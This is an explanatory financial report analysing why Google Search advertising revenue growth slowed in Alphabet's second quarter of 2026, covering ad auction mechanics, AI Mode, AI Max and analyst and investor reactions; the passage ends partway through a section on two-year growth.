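# Why Google Search revenue growth eased in Alphabet's second quarter of 2026

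## The figures Alphabet reported and how search ads earn money

Google's parent company, Alphabet (2026), reported on 22 July 2026 that advertising on Google Search and related properties brought in $63.27 billion in the second quarter, up 17% from $54.19 billion a year earlier. Growth slowed from 19% in the first quarter, after four quarters of acceleration.

Search revenue reached a record, but its growth rate fell by two percentage points. This small slowdown drew attention because Google had spent the preceding year putting AI-written answers above, and sometimes in place of, the lists of links beside which it sells ads. If those answers earn less than the pages they replace, revenue growth should slow. Other possible causes include a stronger year-earlier quarter and a smaller lift from exchange rates. Growth then slowed much further, to 12% in the third quarter, according to Xinhua's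 *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). That later drop may tempt readers to interpret the second quarter in light of the third.

### Six quarters of Search revenue

Alphabet reports search revenue in a line called "Google Search & other". This line combines ads on Google's search pages with ads on other properties that Google owns, such as Gmail, Google Maps and Google Play, according to Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly filing with the US securities regulator. YouTube has its own line. Alphabet does not report revenue from the search pages alone, so "Search revenue", in the company's remarks and in the press, nearly always means the whole line.

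Search & other also includes revenue from searches people make through other companies' browsers and phones, where Google is the default. Google pays those companies for the traffic, but it records the payments as a cost instead of subtracting them from revenue. A better or worse deal with a phone maker would therefore change Google's profit but not the growth rate of Search & other.

In the series below, the growth rates for 2025 and the revenue figure for the third quarter of that year come from Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Revenue Growth Eases After A Year Of Acceleration* (2026). The last column is calculated from the revenue figures.

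| Quarter | Search & other revenue | Growth from a year earlier | Change from the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $50.7bn | 10% | −6% |
| Q2 2025 | $54.2bn | 12% | +7% |
| Q3 2025 | $56.6bn | 15% | +4% |
| Q4 2025 | $63.1bn | 17% | +11% |
| Q1 2026 | $60.4bn | 19% | −4% |
| Q2 2026 | $63.3bn | 17% | +5% |

Year-over-year growth is the increase since the same quarter a year earlier, divided by the revenue of that earlier quarter. For the second quarter of 2026, in millions of dollars:

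(63,271 − 54,190) ÷ 54,190 = 9,081 ÷ 54,190 = 0.168

That is an increase of 16.8%, which Alphabet rounds to 17%. For the first quarter, Alphabet (2026) reported an increase from $50,702 million to $60,399 million, or 19.1%. The unrounded growth rate therefore fell by about 2.4 percentage points. If revenue had kept growing at the first quarter's rate, second-quarter revenue would have been about $64.6 billion, $1.3 billion more than it was. An explanation of the slowdown has to account for that difference, which is about 2% of the quarter's Search revenue.

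The unrounded figures also change how the series looks. James Sharp's *Alphabet announces Q4 fiscal year 2025 results*, a repost of the company's release, gives revenue of $63,073 million for the fourth quarter of 2025, against $54,034 million a year before. That is growth of 16.7%, practically the same as in the second quarter of 2026. The second-quarter easing could equally be described as a return to the fourth-quarter growth rate after an unusually fast first quarter.

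Revenue can set a record in the same quarter that its growth rate falls, because a record must exceed every earlier quarter, while the growth rate depends only on the comparison base, the same quarter a year earlier. The new record was narrow, exceeding revenue in the fourth quarter of 2025 by $198 million, or about 0.3%.

Search revenue has a yearly rhythm. It peaks with the holiday shopping season, drops after New Year and climbs again in spring. In 2025 the climb from the first quarter to the second was 6.9%. In 2026 it was 4.8%. Both are increases, but the second is smaller, and whenever that happens the year-over-year rate goes down:

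1.191 × 1.048 ÷ 1.069 = 1.168

Google Search revenue rose between the first and second quarters of 2026, but its year-over-year growth rate fell from 19% to 16.8% because revenue had risen by a larger percentage between the same quarters of 2025. The opposite had happened one quarter earlier. Revenue fell by 4% between the fourth quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, yet the growth rate rose from 17% to 19% because revenue had fallen by 6% between the same quarters a year before.

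So year-over-year growth can ease because the second quarter of 2026 was weak or because the second quarter of 2025 was strong, and you can't tell which from the growth rate alone.

### Search within the rest of Alphabet

Search & other makes up more than three quarters of Google's advertising revenue and a little over half of Alphabet's total revenue. The table shows it alongside the other revenue lines, with first-quarter growth rates for comparison. "Network" refers to ads Google places on other companies' websites and apps.

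| Line | Q2 2025 | Q2 2026 | Growth in Q2 2026 | Growth in Q1 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search & other | $54.2bn | $63.3bn | 17% | 19% |
| YouTube ads | $9.8bn | $11.1bn | 13% | 11% |
| Network | $7.4bn | $7.3bn | −1% | −4% |
| All Google advertising | $71.3bn | $81.6bn | 14% | 16% |
| Google Cloud | $13.6bn | $24.8bn | 82% | 63% |
| Alphabet, total | $96.4bn | $119.8bn | 24% | 22% |

Search was the only part of Alphabet's advertising business where growth eased. YouTube ads grew faster than in the first quarter, and the Network business shrank more slowly. This is some evidence that advertisers were not cutting back generally, but it is not decisive, because the football World Cup began in June and probably helped YouTube most.

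Alphabet's total revenue growth rose from 22% to 24% while Search growth slowed, mostly because of Google Cloud, which rents out computing power and AI models to businesses. Cloud's quarterly revenue rose by $11.1 billion from a year earlier, while Search's rose by $9.1 billion. As a result, Search's share of Alphabet's revenue fell from 56% to 53%, even though Search was still growing quickly.

### How a search ad earns

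Google auctions the ad space on its results page separately for each search. Advertisers choose which kinds of search they want to appear on, or let Google's software choose, and either set the most they will pay for a click or give the software a target to bid towards. When somebody searches, Google automatically runs an auction among the ads that match the query. Many searches attract no bidders, because somebody looking up a fact such as the capital of Mongolia usually isn't about to buy anything.

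The highest bid does not always win, because advertisers pay Google only when someone clicks, so Google also estimates how likely each ad is to get a click. Suppose two advertisers compete for a single place. The first bids $4 a click, and Google expects 2% of viewers to click. The second bids $3, but Google expects 4% to click. Showing the first ad is worth 8 cents on average and showing the second is worth 12 cents, so the second wins. In the textbook version of this auction, the winner pays just enough per click to match the value of its rival's ad, which here is $2, because 4% of $2 is 8 cents. Google's real auction has more inputs, including minimum prices and judgements of how well an ad suits the query, but the principle is similar.

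Alphabet books revenue from this kind of advertising when a user engages with the ad, and from brand advertising when it displays the ad or a user views it. This timing helps explain a quarter's results, because a change in how people click on search ads in May shows up only in second-quarter revenue, whereas subscription revenue is spread over months.

For click-based ads, revenue is the product of four quantities:

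revenue = searches × ads shown per search × share of ads clicked × price per click

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people make 1,000 searches, Google shows an average of 1.5 ads per search, users click on 4% of the ads, and advertisers pay $2 per click. Google would then show 1,500 ads, get 60 clicks and earn $120, or 12 cents per search. The industry calls this revenue per search monetization, and it equals the number of ads per search times the share of ads clicked times the price per click.

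If searches then rise by 10% while the share of ads clicked falls from 4% to 3.6%, Google shows 1,650 ads but gets only 59.4 clicks and $118.80 in revenue, slightly less than before. More searches therefore raise revenue only if the other three factors together do not fall enough to offset the increase.

Outsiders cannot fill in this formula for Google because Alphabet publishes so few of its inputs. Alphabet does not report the number of searches. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, said in the first-quarter release that queries were at an all-time high, and in the July release he credited AI features with driving their growth, but neither release included a figure. The company also does not publish the number of ads per search or the share that users click. It reports the change in impressions, the number of times it shows an ad, for its Network business but not for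 Search.

Alphabet does publish the year-over-year change in two measures. Paid clicks, which are roughly the first three factors multiplied together, rose 13% in the second quarter, and cost-per-click, the fourth factor, rose 3%. It doesn't publish the underlying totals. The two figures separate the number of clicks from their price, but a 13% rise in clicks could come from more searches, more ads on each page, or users who click more readily. These causes have different implications for the effect of AI answers.

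The formula also doesn't quite match the accounts. Paid clicks include clicks on ads in Gmail, Google Maps and Google Play, where there may be no search. Alphabet calculates cost-per-click from what it calls click-driven revenue, which leaves out any brand advertising in the revenue line.

### AI Overviews and AI Mode

Two AI products now sit inside Google Search, and they stand in different relations to the page that carries the ads.

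An AI Overview is a short summary, written by Google's Gemini models, that appears above the usual list of links on the results page. Google launched the feature in the United States in May 2024. In Alphabet's *2025 Q2 Earnings Call* (2025), Pichai said it reached more than 2 billion people a month, in more than 200 countries and territories. Google's software decides which queries get an Overview, without the user asking for one, so that figure reflects how widely Google shows them more than how many people seek them out.

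An Overview shares the page with ordinary results, so Google can still show ads above or below it, and has also placed some inside it. Overviews could still reduce revenue indirectly, because a user who finds the answer in the summary may stop reading before reaching the ads further down.

AI Mode goes further and replaces the results page with a conversation. The user types, speaks or uploads a picture, gets a written answer with links instead of a ranked list, and can then ask follow-up questions. Google opened AI Mode to all users in the United States in May 2025, had added India by July, and expanded it globally in October. By July 2026 it had more than 1 billion monthly users, according to *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026).

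The year-over-year growth rate for the second quarter of 2026 compares a Search business in which AI Mode was very widely used with one in which it had only just opened, in one large market. But revenue growth kept accelerating for two quarters, to 17% and then 19%, as AI Mode spread around the world. Other gains more than offset any revenue AI Mode may have cost Google in that time.

People also use AI Mode differently. In Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), held in February, Pichai said AI Mode queries were three times as long as traditional searches. He added that nearly one in six used voice or images instead of text, that a significant portion led to a follow-up question, and that daily AI Mode queries per user in the United States had doubled since launch. Advertisers can learn much more about what someone wants from a long query, but it is less likely to match the short phrases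 they have traditionally bid on.

Ads in AI Mode were new and partly experimental when the second quarter began. On the February call, Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, said the company was in the early stages of experimenting. It was testing ads below the AI answer and had announced a pilot, Direct Offers, that lets a retailer show a special deal to a shopper who seems ready to buy. More formats followed in the spring. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on online advertising, dates the debut of Highlighted Answers to 20 May. These are marked sponsored links inside answers that are lists, so someone who asks for good hotels in Lisbon may find a paid entry among the suggestions. Google also began adding extra links to text ads to suit the conversation. A format that appeared on 20 May could bring in revenue for at most the last six weeks of the quarter, and probably contributed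 much less than a mature format would.

Whether AI Mode lowers revenue depends heavily on whether its searches add to ordinary ones or replace them. In the earlier invented example, 1,000 searches earn $120. Suppose people make 100 searches in AI Mode that show no ads. If these are additional searches, revenue stays at $120 and the average per search drops from 12 cents to 10.9. If they replace 100 ordinary searches, which is called displacement, revenue drops to $108 and the average to 10.8 cents. The averages are almost the same, but revenue falls only in the second case. Real AI Mode searches carry some ads, so the actual effect would be milder, but evidence that an AI search earns less than an ordinary one is not enough by itself to show whether Google's revenue suffers.

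In 2026 Google began to combine AI Overviews and AI Mode. By February it had made it easier to go from an Overview to a conversation in AI Mode, and in July Pichai described the two as a single search experience. A person can now start on an ordinary results page with ordinary ads, read the summary at the top, ask a further question and end up in AI Mode, where the advertising is different. This makes it unclear whether to count one search or two, and which product to credit if the person clicks on an ad along the way. Alphabet includes revenue from both products in Search & other and publishes no separate figure for either.

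## Google's account in July: more searches and better-matched ads

On its earnings call of 22 July, Alphabet (2026) presented 17% growth as a success, and no one on the call mentioned that the rate had been 19% a quarter earlier. Nine analysts asked questions, mostly about chips, computing capacity and AI models. The only question about search advertising came from Ron Josey of Citi, who asked how a business of Google's size was still growing so fast. AdExchanger's *Alphabet Smashes Ad Revenue Earnings Again* said that investors never raised ads in the question period. That overlooks Josey's question, though the subject did get very little time.

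In reply, Philipp Schindler, the chief business officer, credited "many parts of our business working well together" and a deep integration of Gemini into the advertising system. He said all the major industries contributed, with retail adding the most, followed by finance, technology, media and entertainment. The ranking is by how much each industry added rather than how fast it grew, so a sector as large as retail would probably come near the top in most quarters.

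Schindler and Pichai made the fuller case in four steps, at different points in the call. They said that AI features lead people to search more, that Gemini interprets long queries well enough to match ads to them, that advertisers reach those queries through a tool called AI Max, and that new formats put ads in AI Mode. In the revenue formula, the first step raises the number of searches and the other three raise revenue per search.

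### Whether AI adds searches

Pichai told investors that AI Mode is "driving an incremental increase in Search queries overall", which would mean that its searches add to ordinary ones and don't replace them.

Pichai gave no number and did not explain how Google had measured the increase. Google may well have withheld AI Mode from a random group of users and compared how much they searched with how much other users did. A rising total alone would not show that AI Mode caused the increase, because queries also rise for reasons unrelated to AI.

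One such reason was the football World Cup, during which Search usage reached an all-time high, according to Pichai. The tournament ran from 11 June to 19 July (PPC Land, 2026), so almost half of it fell after the quarter ended, and Pichai did not say when usage peaked. People checking a score are also seldom about to buy anything, so record usage during the World Cup is weak evidence about revenue.

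Two months earlier, Google had explained why it expected more searches. Schindler (2026), in *Google Marketing Live 2026*, told advertisers that a detailed request which might once have taken ten or twenty searches now takes a single "supersearch", or one conversation. He then cited the Jevons paradox. The nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because people found so many new uses for cheap steam power. Schindler argued that people likewise search more when searching becomes easier.

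These two claims imply opposite changes in the number of searches, which equals the number of things people look into multiplied by the searches each one takes. Suppose people look into 100 things and need ten searches for each, or 1,000 in all. If ten of those things move to AI Mode and take one search each, the total falls to 910, and people must make 90 more searches to return to 1,000. They might, but the Jevons paradox holds only in some markets. People who insulate their houses, for example, usually burn less fuel. Schindler also said that searches in AI Mode had doubled every quarter since launch, but that doesn't show whether they added to ordinary searches or replaced them.

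Another problem is that nobody on the call defined a query. In an ordinary search, it is whatever the user types into the box, but in a conversation it is less obvious what counts as one. Some website owners found entries such as "yes" and "yes, pricing" in Search Console, the free tool in which Google lists the searches that brought up their pages. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Shows AI Mode Queries, Not In Generative AI Reports* (2026) traced these entries to AI Mode and quoted Google's documentation for the tool, under which a follow-up question in AI Mode counts as a new query.

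Google may count queries differently when it reports to investors. If it uses the same rule, someone who asks AI Mode about hotels and then types "yes" twice has made three queries, and the total could reach a record even if people looked up no more than before. The rule is defensible, since someone who refined an ordinary search three times also made three queries, but it makes query totals hard to compare across the years in which AI Mode spread.

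If that hotel conversation contains one ad, Google can count it as one search with one ad or as three searches with an average of a third of an ad each. Counting it as three triples the first factor in the formula and cuts the second to a third, so revenue is the same under either rule. A record number of queries is therefore weak evidence about revenue, even if everything Pichai said about it is correct.

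### Finding ads for long queries

Google earns nothing from additional searches unless it can find ads for them, which used to be difficult for long queries. Google's *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026) describes a person who asks for low-maintenance ways to make a house smell like a spa or a rainy forest. A shop that bids on the keyword "reed diffuser" could easily miss this person, who may be ready to buy one but hasn't named a product.

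On the July call Schindler said that Gemini can work out what a user wants from such a query and find a relevant ad. The system predicts how useful each ad will be to the user and how much value it will bring the advertiser. With better predictions, more searches would have an eligible ad, and users would click on more of the ads they saw. Advertisers could also pay more per click. A shop that makes $40 on a sale and sells to one in twenty people who click can afford up to $2 a click. If better matching raises that to one in sixteen, it can afford $2.50. More eligible bidders would also push prices up, and Schindler said that Google's AI agents for small businesses had brought in hundreds of thousands of new customers since January.

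The only figure Schindler gave for this step was a 20% improvement in showing highly relevant shopping ads, the listings that display a product. This measures relevance, presumably as Google scores it, rather than clicks or revenue, and the effect on clicks could be much smaller. To use invented numbers, if the share of shopping ads that are highly relevant rose from 50% to 60%, and users clicked on 4% of those ads and 2% of the others, clicks per hundred ads would rise from 3.0 to 3.2, or about 7%. Schindler did not give the starting level or say how long the improvement took.

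### AI Max and the 15% figure

Advertisers use AI Max to hand much of this matching over to Google. PPC Land described its three functions when reporting on early tests. Search term matching shows an ad on queries outside the advertiser's keyword list that Google's software classes as relevant, based on the keywords, existing ads and web pages. Text customization writes headlines and descriptions. Final URL expansion sends people who click to whichever page of the advertiser's site seems most suitable, even if the advertiser chose a different one.

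Google opened AI Max to advertisers as a beta in May 2025. It left beta in April 2026, when Ervin (2026), in *We’re upgrading Dynamic Search Ads to AI Max*, put the number of users in the hundreds of thousands. In July, Schindler reported half a million. These advertisers chose the tool, because Google's automatic upgrades from older features were not due to begin until September 2026, or February 2027 for Dynamic Search Ads, which builds ads from a website's content. But Google also recommends AI Max to advertisers who want its new AI formats, so some may have adopted it to get access rather than because it had worked for them. The count also doesn't measure spending, since a florist trying AI Max on one small campaign presumably counts as much as a large retailer.

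Schindler then said that advertisers who adopt AI-powered campaigns "see an average of 15% more conversions or value on Search". AdExchanger printed 50%, but the transcript of the call and a second transcript, StatementDog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), both have 15%. Someone probably misheard "fifteen" as "fifty".

A conversion is whatever the advertiser wants from a click, such as a purchase or a request for a quote. Schindler added that the gain came at a similar ROAS, or return on ad spend, which is the value of an advertiser's conversions divided by what it pays for the ads. AdExchanger described an improvement in conversions *or* in that return, and for Google's revenue the difference is a large one:

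ad spending = value of conversions ÷ return on ad spend

If the value rises by 15% and the return stays the same, spending must also rise by 15%. So Schindler's figure, taken at face value, implies that adopters pay Google about 15% more. Google has not said what share of Search revenue comes from these advertisers. If it were a fifth, their extra spending would add 3% to the total, and if it were half, 7.5%.

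The 15% figure covers both AI Max and Performance Max, an older type of automated campaign. Advertisers who were already using Performance Max a year ago add nothing to year-over-year growth by continuing to use it. Google has published other figures for AI Max, including one on its help page for advertisers, and each is based on a different comparison.

| Gain in conversions or their value | Advertisers covered | Compared with | Given by |
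|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | Non-retail | Not using AI Max | Google |
| 27% | Non-retail, relying mainly on narrow keyword matching | Manual campaigns | Schindler, May 2026 |
| 7% | Non-retail, using all three functions | Using search term matching alone | Ervin |
| 15% | Users of AI Max or Performance Max | Not stated | Alphabet, July 2026 |

The 27% figure comes from advertisers who got more than 70% of their conversions from exact or phrase matching, the settings that keep ads closest to the chosen keywords. Search Engine Land's *How to tell if Google's AI Max for search is actually working* expected the biggest lift for such advertisers and a smaller one for those who already use broad matching. The first three figures leave out retailers, which Schindler named as the largest source of Search growth.

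All four figures come from Google's own data. Advertisers who choose a tool may already have growing businesses, bigger budgets or better records of their sales, so they might have gained conversions without it. The average may also leave out advertisers who turned AI Max off because they disliked the results. Google offers experiments that compare a campaign with and without AI Max, which would reduce some of these problems, but Schindler did not say whether the 15% came from them.

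Even a perfect experiment on one advertiser would not measure how much Google gains, because advertisers compete for the same searches. Suppose AI Max gets an insurer a click for $2.10 that a rival would otherwise have bought for $2. The insurer records a new customer, the rival loses one, and Google gains ten cents. Google gains the full $2.10 only if nobody was advertising on that search before.

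In his answer to Josey, Schindler said AI Max was opening up "billions of net new searches" that Google could not really have earned money from before. If so, most of the revenue from them would be new. But he did not say over what period, and the revenue may be smaller than "billions" suggests. At a hypothetical 10 cents each, ten billion searches would bring in $1 billion, about a ninth of the increase in Search revenue over the year.

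His example of a satisfied customer was AAA Auto Club Enterprises, which sells insurance in the United States. It got 17% more conversions with AI Max, and its cost per lead fell by 11%. If each conversion was a lead, its spending rose by about 4% (1.17 × 0.89 = 1.04), a modest gain for Google.

Independent tests published in November 2025 were less favorable, finding that conversions through AI Max cost more than those from exact, phrase or broad matching in the same campaigns, according to PPC Land's report on the July results. This need not contradict Google. If an advertiser gets 100 conversions at $50 each and AI Max adds 14 at $70, the average cost rises to $52.46, which Google could fairly call similar, though the additional conversions cost 40% more than the rest. The advertiser's total spending rises by almost 20%. The tests therefore cast doubt on how good AI Max is for advertisers,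 but it could still raise Google's revenue, at least until advertisers notice the price of the additional conversions and cut back.

### Ads inside AI Mode

Schindler named three additions Google was making to ads in AI Mode, each of which would raise revenue differently. One was contextual site links, which are extra links on text ads. A person who has been asking about family rooms might see a link to a hotel's page about them, not just its home page. This could raise the share of ads that users click, though it doesn't create another place for an ad.

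The Direct Offers pilot began in January with Chewy, Gap and L'Oréal. In May Google announced that retailers would be able to bundle promotions and let shoppers check out on the spot, and that travel companies would join. A well-timed discount could raise both clicks and sales, which could make retailers willing to pay more for the ad. Highlighted Answers are paid entries in lists of suggestions. They put ads where the user is already reading and let Google show an ad in an answer that might otherwise have had none.

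Google was testing a fourth format, Conversational Discovery ads, in which Gemini writes an ad in response to the user's question. Schindler did not mention this format in July.

Schindler described the new ad formats more cautiously than PPC Land, which took their appearance on the call as a sign that advertising in AI Mode had become a real source of revenue. He said Direct Offers were "gaining momentum", with IHG Hotels & Resorts due to join "soon", and Highlighted Answers were showing "early user traction", a term companies usually use when a product does not yet earn much revenue. Google gave no revenue figure for AI Mode or AI Max. For ordinary results pages with an AI Overview, Schindler said only that monetization remained encouraging.

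### The same account for a faster quarter

Google's explanation applies equally well to the first quarter, when Search revenue grew by 19%. Queries were at a record then too, and Gemini was already matching ads to long searches. Most of what Google described grew between the two quarters, as more advertisers adopted AI Max, AI Mode kept spreading and Google introduced Highlighted Answers. Comparing each quarter with the same one a year earlier hardly changes this, because AI Max did not exist in the first quarter of 2025 and was a new beta for only the last eight weeks of the second.

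If these were the main forces behind growth, they should have contributed at least as much in the second quarter as in the first, and the growth rate should have held steady or risen, but it fell by 2.4 points. Google may be right about why Search revenue grew, but then something else must have slowed the growth, which the executives did not discuss. Anat Ashkenazi, the finance chief, came closest when she warned that comparisons would become harder in the third quarter.

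## How Search Engine Journal and analysts read the July figures

Search Engine Journal, a trade publication for people who work on search rankings and search ads, ran one of the few July headlines that mentioned the slowdown. Its senior news writer, Matt Southern, reported that growth had slowed from 19% to 17%, the first easing after four quarters of acceleration, but was still positive.

In the article, Southern relayed Google's explanation that AI features, Gemini and AI Max drove the growth. Southern named no cause for the slowdown and did not suggest that AI answers were responsible, but noted that Google had not disclosed how much AI Max or any single industry had contributed. Southern ended by asking whether the second quarter was a temporary slowdown or "the start of a slower run", and wrote that forecasts assuming continued acceleration might need another look if the first quarter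 turned out to be the peak.

Search Engine Journal's follow-up the same week, *Google’s Q2*, reported the slowdown again and then discussed Google's claims about clicks to websites, which outsiders can't check. Clicks probably mattered more to its readers than the slowdown, since many of them depend on Google for visitors. Southern had already warned them that a strong revenue quarter for Google doesn't necessarily bring their sites more traffic.

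Southern also compared the industries behind the growth with those of the previous quarter. Retail led in the July figures, followed by finance, technology, media and entertainment. In the first quarter, Google had highlighted retail and finance, with health also contributing. A reader might conclude that health advertisers had pulled back.

AllMind's transcript of the July call gives little support for that. Schindler gave the longer list in his reply to Ron Josey and ended it with "and so on", so he may have stopped before mentioning health. In the prepared remarks, he and Ashkenazi each named only retail and finance as the largest contributors to Search, the same pair that had led the first quarter. The ranking could not explain the slowdown anyway, because it gives no amounts. Retail's contribution could have shrunk enough to cause the whole slowdown and still have been the largest.

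### What analysts had forecast

Banks and research firms forecast each line of Alphabet's revenue, and data services average these forecasts into a "consensus". For second-quarter Search revenue, the financial news service StreetAccount put the average at $63.4 billion. Alphabet reported $63.3 billion, up 17%. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ad Revenue Up 14.5% With Revenue Up 24%* (2026) described this as roughly in line with the consensus, though it was about $130 million, or 0.2%, below it.

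The forecast also implies a growth rate, using the $54.19 billion of a year earlier:

63.4 ÷ 54.19 = 1.170

Analysts had therefore expected growth of about 17.0%. Actual growth was 16.8%, so they had predicted nearly all of the slowdown. Southern's warning about forecasts built on continued acceleration doesn't apply to their forecast, because they had already assumed that acceleration would stop.

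The average does not show why analysts expected this. Some may have allowed for a stronger year-earlier quarter, and others may have assumed that AI Mode would earn less than ordinary results. The average helps explain the calm reaction, because investors respond mainly to surprises.

Cloud accounted for most of the revenue above analysts' forecasts. Ortutay (2026), in *Alphabet’s SpaceX stake fuels a $98 billion gain, beating estimates*, reported for the Associated Press that analysts had expected total revenue of $117.06 billion, according to the data company FactSet. Alphabet reported $119.8 billion. At S&P Global, Kataria (2026), in *Alphabet postQ*, used Visible Alpha's forecasts instead and found total revenue 2.2% above consensus and Cloud revenue 10% above. Those percentages imply that Alphabet took in about $2.6 billion more than analysts expected and that about $2.3 billion of it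 came from Cloud, leaving little from Search and the rest of the business.

Kataria gave no consensus figure for Search and called its performance "resilient". Analysts then raised their forecasts of Alphabet's third-quarter revenue by 2.2%, to $126.9 billion, and most of the upgrades again came from Cloud.

### Strong growth as evidence about AI

Other analysts were similarly positive. *Alphabet Q2 FY 2026*, from the technology research firm Futurum Group, called Search and YouTube "durable", and Morningstar's *Alphabet earnings* cited "continued strength in Search" and good adoption of AI Mode. These descriptions fit a business growing by 17%, but they do not address how growth changed from the first quarter.

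Morningstar also kept its estimate of an Alphabet share's value at $433, well above the market price. Such estimates depend on profits many years ahead, so a two-point change in one quarter's growth would rarely change them. Morningstar did forecast "continued acceleration", but it tied this to hardware sales in 2027 rather than to Search. The hardware is the AI chips that Google has begun selling to other companies.

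Nate Elliott, an analyst at the market research firm Emarketer, went further, telling Ortutay that the rise in search ad revenue supported Google's view of AI as "additive to search, not a replacement". The Australian trade publication AdNews took its headline from the phrase: *Google's search advertising shows 'AI is additive'*.

Elliott's inference counts against the most pessimistic view of AI answers, that they were replacing ordinary searches on a large scale and earning next to nothing. If that were true, Search revenue would hardly have grown by 17%. But the inference doesn't rule out a smaller loss. If revenue would have grown by 20% without AI Mode, and AI Mode replaced enough well-paying searches to take away three percentage points, growth would still have been 17%, and analysts would still have called it strong.

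Elliott cited revenue as evidence for Google's claim about the number of queries, but better ad matching could raise revenue even if AI Mode added no queries. If fast revenue growth counts in favor of Google's claim, slower growth should count slightly against it. Elliott's quoted remarks don't mention the slowdown.

### Spending, cloud and the share price

Alphabet's shares first rose $2.71, to $344.62, in trading after the results, according to Ortutay, but Axios' *What worried investors about Alphabet* reported a slide that same evening. On Thursday the shares were down about 7%, according to The Motley Fool's *Google Search Revenue Grew 17% Last Quarter, Down From 19%*.

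Axios found no clear reason for the slide and offered three guesses, none of which was Search growth:

- Alphabet raised its planned capital spending for 2026, most of which goes on data centers and the machines inside them, to between $195 billion and $205 billion. Wall Street had expected $187.1 billion.
- The operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs, was 34%. It was higher than a year earlier but lower than in the first quarter.
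- Free cash flow was negative, which according to FactSet had not happened in any quarter since Google went public in 2004. Alphabet's operations generated $39.1 billion in cash, and it spent $44.9 billion on capital projects.

Morningstar, Kataria and The Motley Fool also attributed the fall to spending. They could not know each seller's reasons, but the forecasts make their explanation plausible. The midpoint of the new spending range was about $13 billion above analysts' expectations, while Search revenue was almost exactly on forecast. Some investors may still have sold because of Search, particularly after Ashkenazi warned of harder comparisons in the third quarter.

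Even before the results, investors were watching things other than Search. In a preview, the broker Pepperstone said the main focus was Google Cloud and gave a consensus forecast of about 64% growth. Cloud grew by 82%. A net gain of $98 billion, mostly from Alphabet's stake in the rocket company SpaceX, also lifted its quarterly profit to $112 billion.

Fortune (2026) raised concerns about a loop in Alphabet's dealings with the AI company Anthropic. Google invests in Anthropic, Anthropic pays Google for computing power, and Google books the rise in Anthropic's valuation as earnings. A two-point change in one growth rate was easy to miss beside sums and questions of this size.

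AdExchanger tried to measure the shift in attention by counting words on the earnings call. "TPUs", Google's AI chips, came up 28 times, while "advertiser", "advertisers" and "advertising" together came up 21 times. AdExchanger overstated the imbalance by placing all 21 in the scripted remarks, since Josey and Schindler both used the word "advertisers" in their exchange about search ads.

Alphabet's presentation also made the slowdown harder to spot, because executives compared the quarter with the same one a year earlier. Listeners heard "17%" and had to remember the 19% from April. PPC Land described the new pace as just below the old one, but under the heading "Search advertising accelerates on deeper Gemini integration". Search had slowed by both obvious measures, as its growth rate fell and its year-over-year increase in dollars shrank from $9.7 billion in the first quarter to $9.1 billion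 in the second.

### The comparison base and the chatbot worry

Daniel Sparks offered a cause in his Motley Fool article. He observed that almost nobody seemed to have noticed the slowdown, and argued that it deserved more attention than the investment gain or the spending plans. Investors were increasingly asking how much of Google's business AI chatbots could take, and those who expected the shares to fall had been waiting for Search to slow.

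Sparks then argued that this slowdown was not the one they were waiting for, and blamed the comparison base. First-quarter growth built on a year-earlier quarter that had itself grown by only 10%, while second-quarter growth built on one that had grown by 12%. Multiplying each pair of growth rates gives the growth over two years:

first quarter: 1.10 × 1.19 = 1.309

second quarter: 1.12 × 1.17 = 1.310

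Search revenue had therefore grown by about 31% over two years in both quarters. Sparks concluded that the slowdown looked more like the result of a tougher year-earlier comparison than of a change in demand.

Sparks also cited the Gemini app's 950 million monthly users and Pichai's statement that AI features were driving query growth, and wrote that this was the opposite of what losing ground to AI assistants should look like. The Gemini figure is weak support for that argument because Gemini is itself an AI assistant, and someone who asks it a question may be skipping a Google search, just as they would with a rival chatbot. Gemini's growth could be good for Google and still take searches away from the pages that carry search ads.

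The article also set out the case for worrying about chatbots. If people gradually move their questions from the search bar to AI assistants, Sparks wrote, the damage could appear "slowly, then all at once". Sparks did not think the second-quarter results showed this, but acknowledged that the worry concerns the next several years and doesn't depend on any one quarter's results.

No analyst in this coverage blamed the slowdown on chatbots or on Google's own AI answers. Sparks considered the risk that chatbots could take searches away from Google, but not the possibility that AI answers could earn Google less per search.

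The Motley Fool owns Alphabet shares and recommends them, and Sparks favored holding on to the stock. Sparks did name a result that would be a reason to worry, which was a fall in the two-year growth rate from 31%. Search had grown by 15% in the third quarter of 2025, so the one-year rate needed to keep two-year growth at 31% was:

1.31 ÷ 1.15 = 1.139

By this test, growth could slow from 17% to about 14% in the third quarter without any sign of weaker demand.

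## The case for harder comparisons and currency

In her prepared remarks in July, Anat Ashkenazi gave investors two reasons to expect slower Search growth. From the third quarter, Alphabet would be comparing Search revenue with that of a year earlier, when growth had begun to accelerate. Exchange rates, which had added about one percentage point to the company's revenue growth in the second quarter, would slightly reduce growth, mainly in Search and YouTube ads.

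Both warnings concerned the third quarter, and Ashkenazi did not say how much either factor would reduce Search growth. S&P Global (2026) repeated the warnings and described the currency effect as modest. The same two factors could also explain most of the easing in the second quarter. Daniel Sparks made the case for harder comparisons in his Motley Fool article. The case for currency is stronger and rests on figures that Alphabet publishes.

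### When last year's gain drops out

Companies say they are "lapping" a strong period when it becomes the comparison base. Suppose a business grows by 10% a year, and in July 2025 it makes a lasting improvement that raises revenue by 5%. For the next four quarters it grows by 15.5% (1.10 × 1.05 = 1.155). If it makes no further improvements, growth returns to 10% in the third quarter of 2026, because the year-earlier figure then includes the 5% gain too.

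A harder comparison is at best a partial explanation, because it accounts for the lower growth rate but not for the company's failure to repeat last year's gain.

The timing of the harder comparison also fits poorly. Ashkenazi said the acceleration began in the third quarter of 2025, when Search growth rose from 12% to 15%. In Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript* for that quarter, Schindler likewise credited "accelerated growth in Search and YouTube". By that dating, the second quarter of 2026 was still being compared with a quarter before the acceleration. Sparks relied on a smaller rise in growth, from 10% to 12%, in the second quarter of 2025.

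### Growth over two years

Sparks calculated a two-year figure of about 31% for the first and second quarters. The same calculation gives about 29% for the third quarter, for which Xinhua reported growth of 12%.

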